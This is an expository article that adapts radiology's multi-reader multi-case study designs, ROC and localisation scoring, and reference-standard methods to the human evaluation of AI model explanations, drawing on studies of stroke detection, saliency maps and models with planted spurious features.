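# Reader Studies for Judging Model Explanations: Applying Radiology's Methods to Human Evaluation

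## What a reader study is, and how explanations are usually tested

A reader study is an experiment that radiologists use to test an imaging method. Several doctors look at the same patient images and record what they see. Researchers then score the answers against an independent finding of what each patient had. The result measures how well doctors diagnose with the method, which can differ a lot from how much they like it.

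Researchers who build explanations of artificial intelligence (AI) models have a similar problem. An explanation should help a person judge what a model has done, and only an experiment with people can show whether it does.

Jeong, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, ran a typical reader study to test whether commercial software that marks suspected strokes on brain scans helps doctors find them. They drew 250 patients from a hospital's stroke registry: 130 with strokes so small or so recent that doctors easily miss them, 40 with larger strokes, and 80 who had had a brief stroke-like attack that left no visible damage. Five doctors, four of them trainees, read all 250 scans twice, four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. For each scan, they said whether a stroke was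 present, rated their confidence from 0 (definitely no stroke) to 4 (definitely a stroke), and outlined the damage if they had said yes. They did not know the patients' symptoms, what proportion of the patients had strokes, or how accurate the software was.

A panel of three senior specialists had already determined the right answer for each patient from clinical records and a follow-up scan. By the panel's answers, the five doctors found 74.6% of the strokes when reading without the marks and 90.6% with them. They also raised more false alarms with the marks, correctly clearing 84.0% of stroke-free scans, down from 88.8%. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader rates a random stroke scan above a random stroke-free one, rose from 0.85 to 0.93. The panel members co-wrote the study and another co-author works for the software's maker,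 so an independent replication would be welcome.

On its own, the software put false marks on the scans of nearly half of the patients in the full registry who had no visible stroke. But the study graded doctors using the software, and they ignored most of the false marks.

### Why radiology uses several readers and many cases

Some terms from this example also apply to studies of explanations. A case is one unit to be judged, here one patient's scans, and a reader is a person who judges the cases. A condition is what the researchers compare, here reading with and without the marks. Radiologists usually call it a "modality" or "test". In a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, several readers judge many cases under two or more conditions, and the researchers generalise the result to new readers and new cases. The study is fully crossed if every reader judges every case under every condition,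 as the five doctors did in 2,500 readings. According to *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, this is the most common design and the most efficient for a given number of readers and cases.

Jeong's results also show why one doctor would not have been enough, since a single doctor's results can't show how unusual that doctor is. The neuroradiologist's AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.95 with the software, which on its own would have suggested a large benefit. The senior neurology resident's AUC rose by 0.04, while the share of stroke-free scans the resident correctly called clear fell from 72.5% to 58.8%.

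The choice of cases matters as much. Without the software, the doctors found all of the larger strokes but only 66.8% of the small or very early ones. A study of only larger strokes would therefore have shown no gain in detection.

Radiologists only gradually came to see themselves as fallible observers, an idea that Lysen, in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, dates to the late 1940s. Mass X-ray screening for tuberculosis and for black lung disease in miners revealed alarming disagreement about the same films. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, treated the assessment of X-ray techniques as a statistical problem. The best-known figures come from the radiologist Garland's work with 5,000 chest X-rays. *Let us talk about mistakes* gives his discrepancy rates as 30% between readers and 21% between repeat readings by the same reader.

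Garland's percentages show that readers vary, but not who was right. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* points out that an interpretation counts as wrong only by an appropriate reference standard, meaning an independent determination of the right answer. The modern reader study therefore needs both a reference standard and a statistical analysis that treats readers and cases as samples from larger populations (random effects).

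The fullest official account of the method is *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before sale. It is written for makers of computer-assisted detection software, which draws a doctor's attention to places on an image that may be abnormal. The guidance covers the choice of readers and cases, the comparison condition, the rating scale, the reference standard and the analysis, and its appendix lists biases that can distort a reader study. It recommends the MRMC design but is not binding, so *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* overstates its force by describing the design as an FDA requirement. FDA regulations do require makers of one class of this software, which includes programs for mammograms and lung nodules, to submit test results showing that it improves readers' performance.

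In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition (Federal Register, 2025) to exempt such software from premarket review when the manufacturer already held a clearance for a related product. Carey reports one reason in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Over several years, the agency had put on hold every application it eventually cleared under one product code, each time partly because of flaws in the performance testing or its results.

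### What a model explanation is

A modern AI model turns an input into an output through a vast number of arithmetic steps that no programmer wrote out, and the output comes without reasons. A model explanation is an account meant to show a person why the model gave an output or what some part of the model does. It may be faithful, meaning it accurately describes what the model computes, or only plausible, meaning it looks convincing.

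A saliency map is an image overlay meant to show which regions influenced the model's output. Grad-CAM is a well-known technique for making these maps, and *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists it among the methods researchers apply to a model after training. The chest X-ray model in *RadPRISM* (2026) produces a map of this general kind, which radiologists see next to the X-ray and the model's yes-or-no prediction.

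A feature attribution scores each piece of the input, such as a word, by how much it contributed to the output. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), the explanations highlight the words that contributed most to a program's decision about whether a product review is fake.

A written rationale explains a model's output in ordinary sentences. For example, the model in *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) takes computed tomography (CT) scans and produces written reasoning along with a structured report.

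Researchers also look inside models for features, which are internal signals that respond only to some inputs, and give each one a short label. *Glyph* (2026) automates both the labelling and the testing of labels for features found in clinical data. Of the radiology-report features it examined, 88.6% had labels that reached 75% accuracy in a discrimination test. A label is a broader claim than a saliency map because it covers the feature's behaviour on every input, not just the reasons for one output.

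### How researchers test explanations

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim divided evaluation methods into three kinds, and much of the field still uses their division. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task with the explanation. In a human-grounded evaluation, people who need not be experts do a simplified task. A functionally-grounded evaluation uses a computed score instead of human participants. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) note that computed scores are not guaranteed to reflect what people prefer.

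A radiology reader study falls slightly short of the application-grounded level. The doctors and scans are real, but no patient's treatment depends on the answers, and the FDA warns that readers who know this may behave differently. For that reason, the agency treats a reader study on past cases as a possible substitute for a field test in actual clinical conditions.

Few papers on model explanations test them with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a professional librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had titles or abstracts that suggested an evaluation with people. The team checked those by hand and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, contained a human study.

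That percentage is a lower bound, and the true share is probably well above it. The search looked for words like "human" or "user" directly before words like "experiment", "test" or "feedback". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues allow for a tenfold error, but even that would raise the share to only 7%.

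Surveys of fewer papers mostly report higher rates of user testing. Suh and colleagues cite a survey by Nauta and others of 300 papers from top AI conferences, in which one in five evaluated its method with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. Wells and Bednarz reviewed 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning and found that 17 had no user testing. Miller and others found no empirical testing in any of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop. One in five is perhaps the best single estimate for mainstream research, which means most explanation methods are not tested on the people they are for.

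A study with human participants can still reveal little about whether an explanation method works. Of the 128 papers with a human study, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many recruited college students even though the intended users were doctors or pilots. Participants often only had to say whether they found the method explainable, or more explainable than an alternative with obvious defects.

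Rong and colleagues reviewed 97 user studies of model explanations from leading conferences on AI and human-computer interaction. The studies measured trust, understanding, usability, or how well the person and model performed together. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood the model, but results were mixed when researchers tested that understanding, for example by having participants predict the model's output (forward simulation). Questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for testing understanding.

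The designs also differ from radiology's. Slightly more than 55% of the studies showed each participant a single condition, and about 30% showed every participant all of them. Single-condition studies usually have at least around 30 participants and have had as many as 1,250. The radiology studies reviewed in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* had a median of six readers. Having many participants gives a good sample of people but does not improve the sample of cases.

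The fake-review experiment in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* has this weakness. Participants saw six reviews, each explained by highlighted words and by a written narrative, and compared the two explanations on a questionnaire. Their answers show which explanation they preferred, but are little evidence of whether either would help anyone catch the program's mistakes. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), 18 computer science students rated displays of a language model's inner workings for clarity, ease of use and plausibility, though the study also scored their comprehension.

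Work that uses radiology's term "reader study" may still leave out the core of the method. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* reserves the term for studies in which readers carry out a specified clinical task and give an objective interpretation. *NV-Reason-CT* reports a preliminary "reader study" in which two radiologists read ten CT cases, first alone and then, after a short distraction, with the model's reasoning. They rated ten statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" to assess perceived quality and usefulness. *RadPRISM* used far more cases, 100 from each of two collections, but only one radiologist assessed each case, so a low rating can't show whether the map was bad or the radiologist was strict.

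*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) follows the logic of a reader study more closely. Participants learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify a series of measurements over time, using a heatmap. The researchers had fixed in advance which stretch of the series decided the classification, so they could score every prediction against a known answer. They made the heatmap overlap that stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant saw only one level of correctness, though, so differences between people add noise to every comparison between levels.

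### How the parts correspond

| Part | Radiology study | Explanation study |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | A doctor of the kind who would use the method | A person who sees the model's output and its explanation |
| Case | One patient's images | One output with its explanation, or one internal feature with its label |
| Condition | Reading with the new method or without it | Reading without an explanation, with explanation A or with explanation B |
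| Task | Decide whether disease is present, and where | Decide whether the output is wrong, or predict what the model will do |
| Reference standard | Biopsy, follow-up or a separate expert panel | The correct output, or a known fact about the model, such as a fault that researchers planted in it |
| Score | Accuracy against the reference standard | Accuracy against the reference standard |

The match is weakest in the rows for the case and the reference standard, because a scan is evidence about a patient, while an explanation is a possibly false claim about a model.

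An experiment by Segeroth, Vosshenrich and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia*, illustrates the difference. Six readers judged heart scans of 119 patients with chest pain, with and without a coloured overlay on the heart muscle. The colours show how far the density of each spot departs from the average for that heart, so the overlay is a measurement of the patient, though it could be mistaken for a saliency map. With it, readers detected 46% of the patients whose heart muscle was damaged or short of blood, compared with 34% without it, but they correctly cleared 75% of the others, compared with 83%. The researchers could calculate these figures because they had an independent diagnosis for every patient. A saliency map that highlighted the same spot would mean that a model had relied on that region, which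 no examination of the patient could confirm.

An explanation study must therefore distinguish what is wrong with the patient from what the model did. A faithful explanation may show that the model reached its output for a bad reason, and a reader who understands it will then trust the output less. Explanations are also harder to check. A doctor who doubts a mark from the stroke software can look at the underlying scan, but someone who doubts an explanation usually has no other way to see how the model reached its output.

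## The reader's task and how answers are scored

Readers in radiology studies make a decision that can be right or wrong, rather than give an opinion of the image, because an image can look fine and still lead them to miss disease.

Platiša, Van Brantegem and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of study design on digital pathology image quality evaluation*, tried both approaches with the same six veterinary pathologists. The researchers made altered copies of microscope images of animal tissue, some blurred, some noisy and some compressed as JPG files. In one experiment, the pathologists marked every inclusion body, a small globule that certain viruses leave in cells. Compression lowered their accuracy by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. In two other experiments, the pathologists gave only opinions and made no diagnosis. They judged the compressed images almost identical to the originals (median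 similarity 4.5 out of 5) and rated their quality no lower. The diagnostic experiment used only 12 original images from three tissue samples, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Measurements of an image can mislead too. Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, scanned 44 cancer patients at three radiation doses and used AI to remove noise. At about half the usual dose, the AI-processed scans had less measured noise than full-dose scans processed with an older method. Yet two radiologists between them found 54.9% of the lesions of 10 mm or less, compared with 79.4% on the full-dose scans. A hospital that relied on the noise measurements might have halved the dose and missed many small lesions.

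Opinions also can't be checked against a right answer. In *Interobserver variability in quality assessment of magnetic resonance images*, a few professionals' quality scores ran opposite to everyone else's, and the researchers could only suggest that these people had used the scale backwards. If the task had been diagnosis, a reader who reversed the scale would have scored far worse than chance, and the mistake would have been obvious.

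### From yes-or-no answers to the ROC curve

The simplest decision is yes or no. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the disease or fault that the reader calls positive. Specificity is the share of cases without it that the reader calls negative. In the stroke study by Jeong and colleagues, the software's marks raised sensitivity and lowered specificity.

Sensitivity and specificity can be hard to interpret together. A reader who says yes to every case has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. When an aid raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, readers may have become better at telling the cases apart, or they may just be saying yes more often.

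Radiologists avoid this problem by asking readers how confident they are. Each confidence level can be used as a cut-off between yes and no, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how the reader would have done at every cut-off. According to *Experimental system for measurement of radiologists' performance by visual search task*, Lusted introduced the method to radiology in 1971, and radiologists have relied on it almost exclusively for comparing performance under different conditions.

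Suppose a reader sees eight written answers from an AI model, each with an explanation. Four of the answers contain a false sentence. The reader rates each answer from 1 (definitely correct) to 5 (definitely contains an error). The four with a false sentence get 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the other four get 3, 2, 1 and 1.

| Ratings that count as "contains an error" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
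| 5 | 25% | 100% |
| 4 or 5 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 to 5 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 to 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 to 5 | 100% | 0% |

Each row gives one point on the ROC curve. The vertical axis is sensitivity, and the horizontal axis is the false alarm rate, which is 100% minus specificity.

One way to calculate the AUC is to compare every false answer with every correct one, which makes 16 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the false answer has the higher rating and 0.5 if the ratings tie. The false answers rated 5 and 4 each beat all four correct answers, for 4 points each. The one rated 3 beats three and ties with one, for 3.5 points. The one rated 2 beats two, ties with one and loses to one, for 2.5 points. The total is 14, and 14 divided by 16 is 0.875. Joining the points of the curve with straight lines and measuring the area underneath gives the same number. *Low tube voltage CT for improved detection of pancreatic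 cancer* uses this second method. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it does not penalise a reader for being cautious or bold. But people have to act at a particular cut-off, so a good report also gives sensitivity and specificity. In Jeong's study, the AUC rose even though the doctors raised more false alarms. The method also needs cases of borderline difficulty. If every error is obvious, nearly all readers will score close to 1 under every condition, and the study can't show whether an explanation helped.

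### Scoring the location

A reader can give the right answer for the wrong reason, for instance by mistaking a healthy blood vessel for a tumour in a patient who has a tumour elsewhere. In localisation ROC (LROC) analysis, the reader therefore marks the most suspicious place as well as rating the case, and gets credit for a positive case only if the mark is in the right place.

In the example above, suppose the reader picked out the wrong sentence in the false answer rated 4. That answer loses its 4 points, and the score falls from 0.875 to 10/16, or 0.625. A reader who guessed would score well below 0.5, because they would also have to pick the right sentence.

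Researchers need a rule for deciding whether a reader has marked the right place. In *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, readers outlined the lesion, and an outline counted as correct if its Dice coefficient with the true lesion was at least 0.5. The Dice coefficient is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Platiša and colleagues instead drew a rectangle around each true lesion and accepted any mark inside it.

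LROC allows one location per case, but a patient may have several tumours. In free-response ROC (FROC) analysis, readers mark as many places as they like and rate their confidence in each mark. The FROC curve plots the share of all true lesions that readers marked against the average number of false marks per case. Because the number of false marks has no upper limit, the area under the curve has no fixed maximum and is awkward to use as a score.

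*EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS* describes a common solution, the alternative FROC (AFROC) curve. The curve counts only the highest-rated false mark on each case, so its horizontal axis and area both range from 0 to 1. When researchers take false marks only from negative cases, the area is the chance that a true lesion gets a higher rating than anything the reader marked on a random negative case. An unmarked lesion counts as having the lowest rating.

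Cases with many lesions could dominate this score, so some researchers weight the lesions so that each case counts equally. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use* uses this weighting to compare how doctors read chest X-rays with and without computer marks. The same analysis would suit a comparison of readers with and without an explanation.

### Predicting what the model will do

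Many explanation studies ask the reader about the model's behavior instead of whether its output is correct. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's output on a new input, which measures whether the explanations have taught the reader how the model generally behaves. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output after a particular change to the input. This measures whether the reader knows which details the output depended on. In both tasks, researchers can find the right answer by running the model.

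Such tests are easy to design badly. If an explanation includes the model's predicted output, as many do, the reader can copy it. And if the model is usually right, a reader who knows the subject can score well by giving the true answer, without learning anything about the model.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their experiment to avoid both problems. They trained 32 undergraduates to use one of five explanation methods on a model that classified either film reviews as positive or negative, or people's incomes as above or below $50,000. One method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around a single input and lists the features with the most weight. A prototype method showed a similar known example. A third method gave rules, a fourth gave a series of edits that would change the output, and the fifth combined the other four.

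In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output on the same new inputs again. None of the new inputs came with an explanation, and the model was wrong on half of them. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an explanation of the model's output on an input and predicted its output on an edited version of that input, which had an even chance of producing the same output.

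Explanations rarely made a clear difference in the 2,166 responses. LIME improved predictions about income by 11 percentage points, and the prototype method improved counterfactual predictions by nearly 10, but the other 18 comparisons in the main results showed no clear effect. These two gains are weak evidence, because chance alone would produce about one apparent success in 20 comparisons. The margins of error were also often around 10 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful method.

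Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether participants would answer the counterfactual question correctly. In the film review test, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The composite was among the best-rated methods but did not clearly improve performance. On the income data, LIME had both the highest average rating and the largest gain, so ratings and performance sometimes agreed.

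Because the explanations always came second, practice may have contributed to the gains. Colin, Fel and colleagues raised this objection in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) and gave each participant only one condition. They recruited 1,150 people online to learn how an image classifier behaved. Each person saw three sets of five training images with the model's predictions, and after each set predicted the model's output on seven new images shown without explanations. The researchers divided accuracy after training with explanations by accuracy after training without them. Their summary of this ratio, which they call an AUC, is the area under a learning curve, not an ROC curve.

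Whether explanations helped people predict a model's output depended on the task. One model used the background, such as snow, to tell huskies from wolves. People who trained without explanations predicted its output correctly about 62% of the time, and those who saw Grad-CAM saliency maps did so about 82% of the time. Maps also helped people predict how a second model sorted two families of leaves, though the methods that helped most were different from those in the first task. None of the six methods helped with a third model, which often confused two species of fox. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of an image the model relied on but not which features it used there, so it helps little when the two animals' ears and snouts look alike. They also found that computed scores of faithfulness did not predict which methods would help people.

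Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VISIONLOGIC*, reused this test with 465 participants and explanations based on visual concepts, such as an animal's ears. Their method raised accuracy by 25% over no explanation on the husky task and by 10% on a task with otters and beavers. The second gain was smaller partly because people without explanations were already right 89% of the time, so no method could have raised accuracy by more than 12%. Two established concept methods, ACE and CRAFT, did no better than no explanation on either task. Nothing helped with the foxes, as in the earlier study, which used a quite different kind of explanation.

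All three studies used classifiers much simpler than today's language models, so their rankings of methods are mainly of historical interest, but their designs remain more relevant. Forward simulation is a good test of whether people understand a model, but someone can predict a model's answers without being able to tell which are wrong.

### Deciding whether the model is wrong

In most real uses, a person making a decision must choose whether to follow the model. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether simulation tasks predict what happens in such decisions. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the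 ingredients it had recognised.

In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the real task, another 102 people made the decision themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and both kinds of explanation. After predicting the AI's decisions, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals, but after making their own decisions, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients.

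Accuracy on the proxy task was 64% with either explanation, so it did not show a difference that appeared in the real task. If a wrong recommendation counts as a positive case, people had a sensitivity of 63% with similar meals and 48% with ingredient lists. Specificity was close, at 78% and 81%. People therefore preferred ingredient lists even though these made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Overall accuracy barely differed because only a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, which is a good reason to report sensitivity and specificity separately.

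Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that people in the real task avoided the effort of checking the ingredient lists and just trusted the AI. When they asked 11 more people to think aloud during the real task, eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, so researchers should avoid asking people to do it while measuring their performance.

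The evidence against proxy tasks is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers one subject area and two kinds of explanation, and the groups were paid differently, $2 for the proxy task and $5 for the real one. Forward simulation may predict real decisions better in other settings, but a researcher who relies on it should show that it does.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) provides further evidence of a gap between preference and performance. People who received explanations they could act on were more accurate and earned larger bonuses than people who received placebo explanations, but the two groups were equally satisfied.

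Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, had 12 people answer quiz questions using a language model's answers about fictional company documents. Participants could open the documents to check the answers. Without warnings about possible errors, they got 78.1% of the questions right. Highlighting suspect sentences in one colour raised this to 84.4%, and using separate colours for contradictions and unsupported claims raised it to 87.5%. Adding a short explanation of each warning left it at 86.9%, although participants tended to rank displays with more information as more useful. The sample was too small to rule out that the explanations helped or harmed. Participants opened the documents 9 times per 20 answers when they had explanations, compared with 12 when they didn't. Some may have read the explanation instead of checking,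 but the evidence for a real difference is weak.

A high rating for an explanation may also partly be a rating of the answer that came with it. *When more precision is worse* (2026) cites evidence that people's ratings of an AI's performance depend strongly on whether they agree with its decision. Hase and Bansal told participants to ignore whether the model was right and found no significant difference between ratings for right and wrong outputs, so clear instructions may help.

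### Scoring a search for faults

Finding a fault is the task closest to radiology's, and the location measures apply to it with little change. For example, Kamei and colleagues used 100 model answers, of which 37 had no planted error, 42 had one and 21 had two, for 84 errors in all. Their participants only had to answer quiz questions, but a reader given the same materials could mark every suspect sentence and rate each mark from 1 to 5.

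A mark would be correct if it fell on a sentence with a planted error. Suppose that, counting only marks with a confidence of at least 3, a reader finds 63 of the 84 errors and makes 20 false marks. This gives one point on the FROC curve, with 75% of errors found and 0.2 false marks per answer. Repeating the calculation at each confidence level gives the rest of the curve. To get a single score, researchers would compare the rating of each planted error with that of the highest-rated false mark on each of the 37 clean answers. They would do this separately for reading with and without explanations.

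If the explanation highlights sentences, a reader could score well by copying the highlights. Researchers can check for this by scoring the highlights alone under the same rules. Comparing the two scores shows how much the reader improved or worsened the answer.

These are errors in the output, but a fault in the model itself, such as relying on snow to recognise wolves, affects many outputs. Each case should therefore be a model with a selection of its outputs and explanations. Researchers would plant one such fault in half of the models. The reader would rate how likely each model is to have a fault and choose the most likely fault from a list, instead of pointing to a location. LROC scoring then works as before. With ten faults on the list, a reader who guessed would score about 0.05, because they would rank a faulty model above a sound one half the time and name the right fault one time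 in ten.

The drawback is that every case requires a separate model. Each model could instead contain several planted faults, scored with FROC, but the faults might interact. The task is also hard. Colin and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people tried to identify which features of synthetic images biased a classifier, and they did no better with any of the tested explanations than without one.

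### What ratings are still good for

Researchers still have reason to ask people what they think of an explanation. People often choose whether to use one, and they may not read an explanation they find confusing or tiresome, even if it would have helped them. Buçinca and colleagues similarly argue that trust and preference may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI system, and they recommend collecting ratings alongside performance measures.

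Ratings can also help explain a result. Some participants in Kamei's study commented that the explanations saved effort or let them answer at once, which fits with the fact that they opened the documents less often. If people strongly prefer an explanation that makes them worse at catching mistakes, that is a warning about how they will use it in practice.

Ratings may be more informative when people give them while doing a real task. When Platiša and colleagues asked pathologists for an opinion of each image during the diagnostic experiment, the pathologists gave lower ratings to the compressed images that had harmed their performance. If larger studies confirm this, such ratings could be a cheap way to choose which explanations to test in a full reader study. For now, researchers should name an accuracy measure as the main result before collecting data, and report ratings separately so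 that high ratings can't offset poor decisions.

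## The reference standard: establishing the right answer

Researchers need a reference standard to score readers, and in radiology it comes from tests and people that can be wrong. The FDA lists the usual sources: an established clinical test such as a biopsy, a later scan or other follow-up examination, the output of another device, or the judgement of doctors who review the case.

A biopsy is the most direct way to confirm a suspected tumour, because a pathologist examines the tissue itself. Doctors rarely take tissue from people who seem healthy, though, so researchers often confirm a negative case by waiting. If no tumour has appeared after a year or two, the patient probably didn't have one at the time of the scan. When neither method gives a clear answer, researchers use a panel of experts, like the three specialists in the stroke study by Jeong and colleagues. A good panel has information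 that the readers lack, such as follow-up scans, because without it the panel would only be adding another reading of the same evidence.

The FDA advises against using anyone who helped set the reference standard as a reader. A panel member who later read the same scans might remember the answers. Even one who had forgotten them would tend to repeat their earlier judgements, so the score would partly measure the doctor's consistency. In an explanation study, this means excluding anyone who planted a fault or decided which outputs were wrong. The people who judge the outputs also shouldn't see the explanations, which might sway them.

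Experts on a panel often disagree. Suppose three experts review 100 scans and split two to one on 12 of them. A majority vote settles all 100, but three other experts might have voted differently on several. The FDA therefore recommends that confidence intervals allow for variation in the reference standard where appropriate, as well as variation between readers and between cases. One way to do this is to recalculate the result many times, each time using the majority vote of three experts drawn at random from the panel, with repeats allowed. The spread of the results shows how much the conclusion depends on who sat on the panel, though with only three experts the estimate is rough. Dropping the 12 disputed scans would be simpler but would make the test easier than real practice.

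### How a faulty answer key distorts the results

If the reference standard is sometimes wrong, a study has imperfect reference standard bias. Suppose 100 patients have a tumour and 100 don't, and the reader and the reference standard each correctly classify 90% of each group, with unrelated errors. Both will be right for 162 patients and wrong for 2, so they will agree on 164 of the 200. The reader's measured accuracy will be 82% instead of the true 90%, and even a perfect reader would score only 90%.

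Measured differences in accuracy shrink too. If an explanation raised a reader's true accuracy from 80% to 90%, accuracy measured against this reference standard would rise from 74% to 82%.

Errors in the reference standard distort measured sensitivity more when positive cases are rare. With 100 tumours among 1,000 patients, the same reference standard would correctly label 90 patients as having a tumour and wrongly label another 90. A perfect reader would agree with only half of these 180 labels, so their measured sensitivity would be 50%.

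Errors in the reference standard can also make a reader look more accurate than they are. If the panel and the reader miss the same faint tumours, the study will count the reader's mistakes as correct answers. This is a particular risk in explanation studies that use one language model to judge another's answers, since the two may make the same mistakes.

Verification bias arises when researchers establish the truth for only some cases and leave out the rest. Suppose 100 patients have cancer and a reader flags 80 of them. All 80 have biopsies, but only 2 of the 20 missed patients do. If the researchers count only patients with biopsies, the reader's sensitivity will appear to be 98% (80 of 82) instead of 80%. The equivalent mistake in an explanation study would be to check only the model outputs that someone had complained about.

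The answer key may also depend on how people made it. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) reanalysed breast cancer images in which five readers had marked cell nuclei, first without help and later with an AI's suggestions on screen. Olayinka compared their marks at 1,144 selected spots with the decisions of a second AI. Overall agreement was almost identical, at 54.66% without the suggestions and 54.73% with them. But in 19.62% of the 5,188 comparisons available under both conditions, a reader agreed with the second AI on one occasion and disagreed on the other.

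The suggestions may not have caused these changes. Radiologists often disagree with their own earlier readings, as Garland found, and these readers had gained experience between the two rounds. The images came from only five patients. When Olayinka varied the statistical assumptions, estimates of agreement without suggestions ranged from 42% to 65%, but the difference between the two conditions was much more stable. When the answer key is uncertain, a comparison between conditions is therefore more reliable than either accuracy figure, provided the errors in the key don't favour one condition.

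### Two right answers for every case

An explanation study needs one reference standard for whether the model's output is correct and another for whether the explanation accurately describes the model. Researchers can establish the first much as radiologists do.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays by looking for a hospital's tag on the image. If an X-ray has the tag and the patient has arthritis, the model's output is correct. An explanation that highlights the tag is faithful to what the model computes, but a doctor would find it absurd. One that highlights the knee joint is plausible but unfaithful, and it would encourage the doctor to trust a model that may fail at another hospital.

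Expert agreement with an explanation shows only that the explanation is plausible. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared saliency maps with reference outlines that two radiologists drew for ten conditions. Three other radiologists drew outlines for comparison. The first two had 18 and 27 years of experience and the other three had 9, 10 and 18, according to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*. Of the seven saliency methods tested, Grad-CAM generally did best, but its average overlap with the reference outlines was still 24% worse than the comparison group's.

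The study was well designed to test whether the maps find disease, with different people setting the reference standard and providing the comparison. But it can't show whether the maps were faithful to the model, because a method that ignored the model and outlined whatever a radiologist would outline would have scored perfectly. The model was excellent at recognising support devices such as tubes and wires, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The map may have misrepresented the model, or it may have accurately shown that the model recognised these patients by something else in the image. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

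### Models with a known fault

The simplest way to know the truth about a model is to use one that people can read directly. A linear model of house prices, for example, multiplies each feature of a house by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so researchers can calculate exactly how much an extra bathroom adds to the predicted price. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes how Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others used such a model to test whether people notice its mistakes. But explanation methods exist mainly for models that nobody can read this way.

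Researchers can instead plant a fault in a more complex model. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. They then tested it on backgrounds with no animal. It labeled the sky as bird and the bamboo forest as dog 97% of the time, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background. The saliency maps they tested did emphasize the background.

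They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that identify dog breeds. The testers saw images with the model's predictions and saliency maps, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With three types of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most testers noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended the faulty model anyway. Testers rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1. They did so mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong, so a planted fault that produces obvious errors is a poor test of an explanation.

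The 2022 study used subtler faults and checked more strictly that the models had learned them. The researchers trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays and added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of the youngest patients. To test a model, they took X-rays it had placed in other age groups, added the signal, and counted how many it then placed in the youngest group. They called a model faulty if more than 85% moved, and sound if fewer than 10% moved for every signal and age group. They built similar models for knee X-rays and dog breeds.

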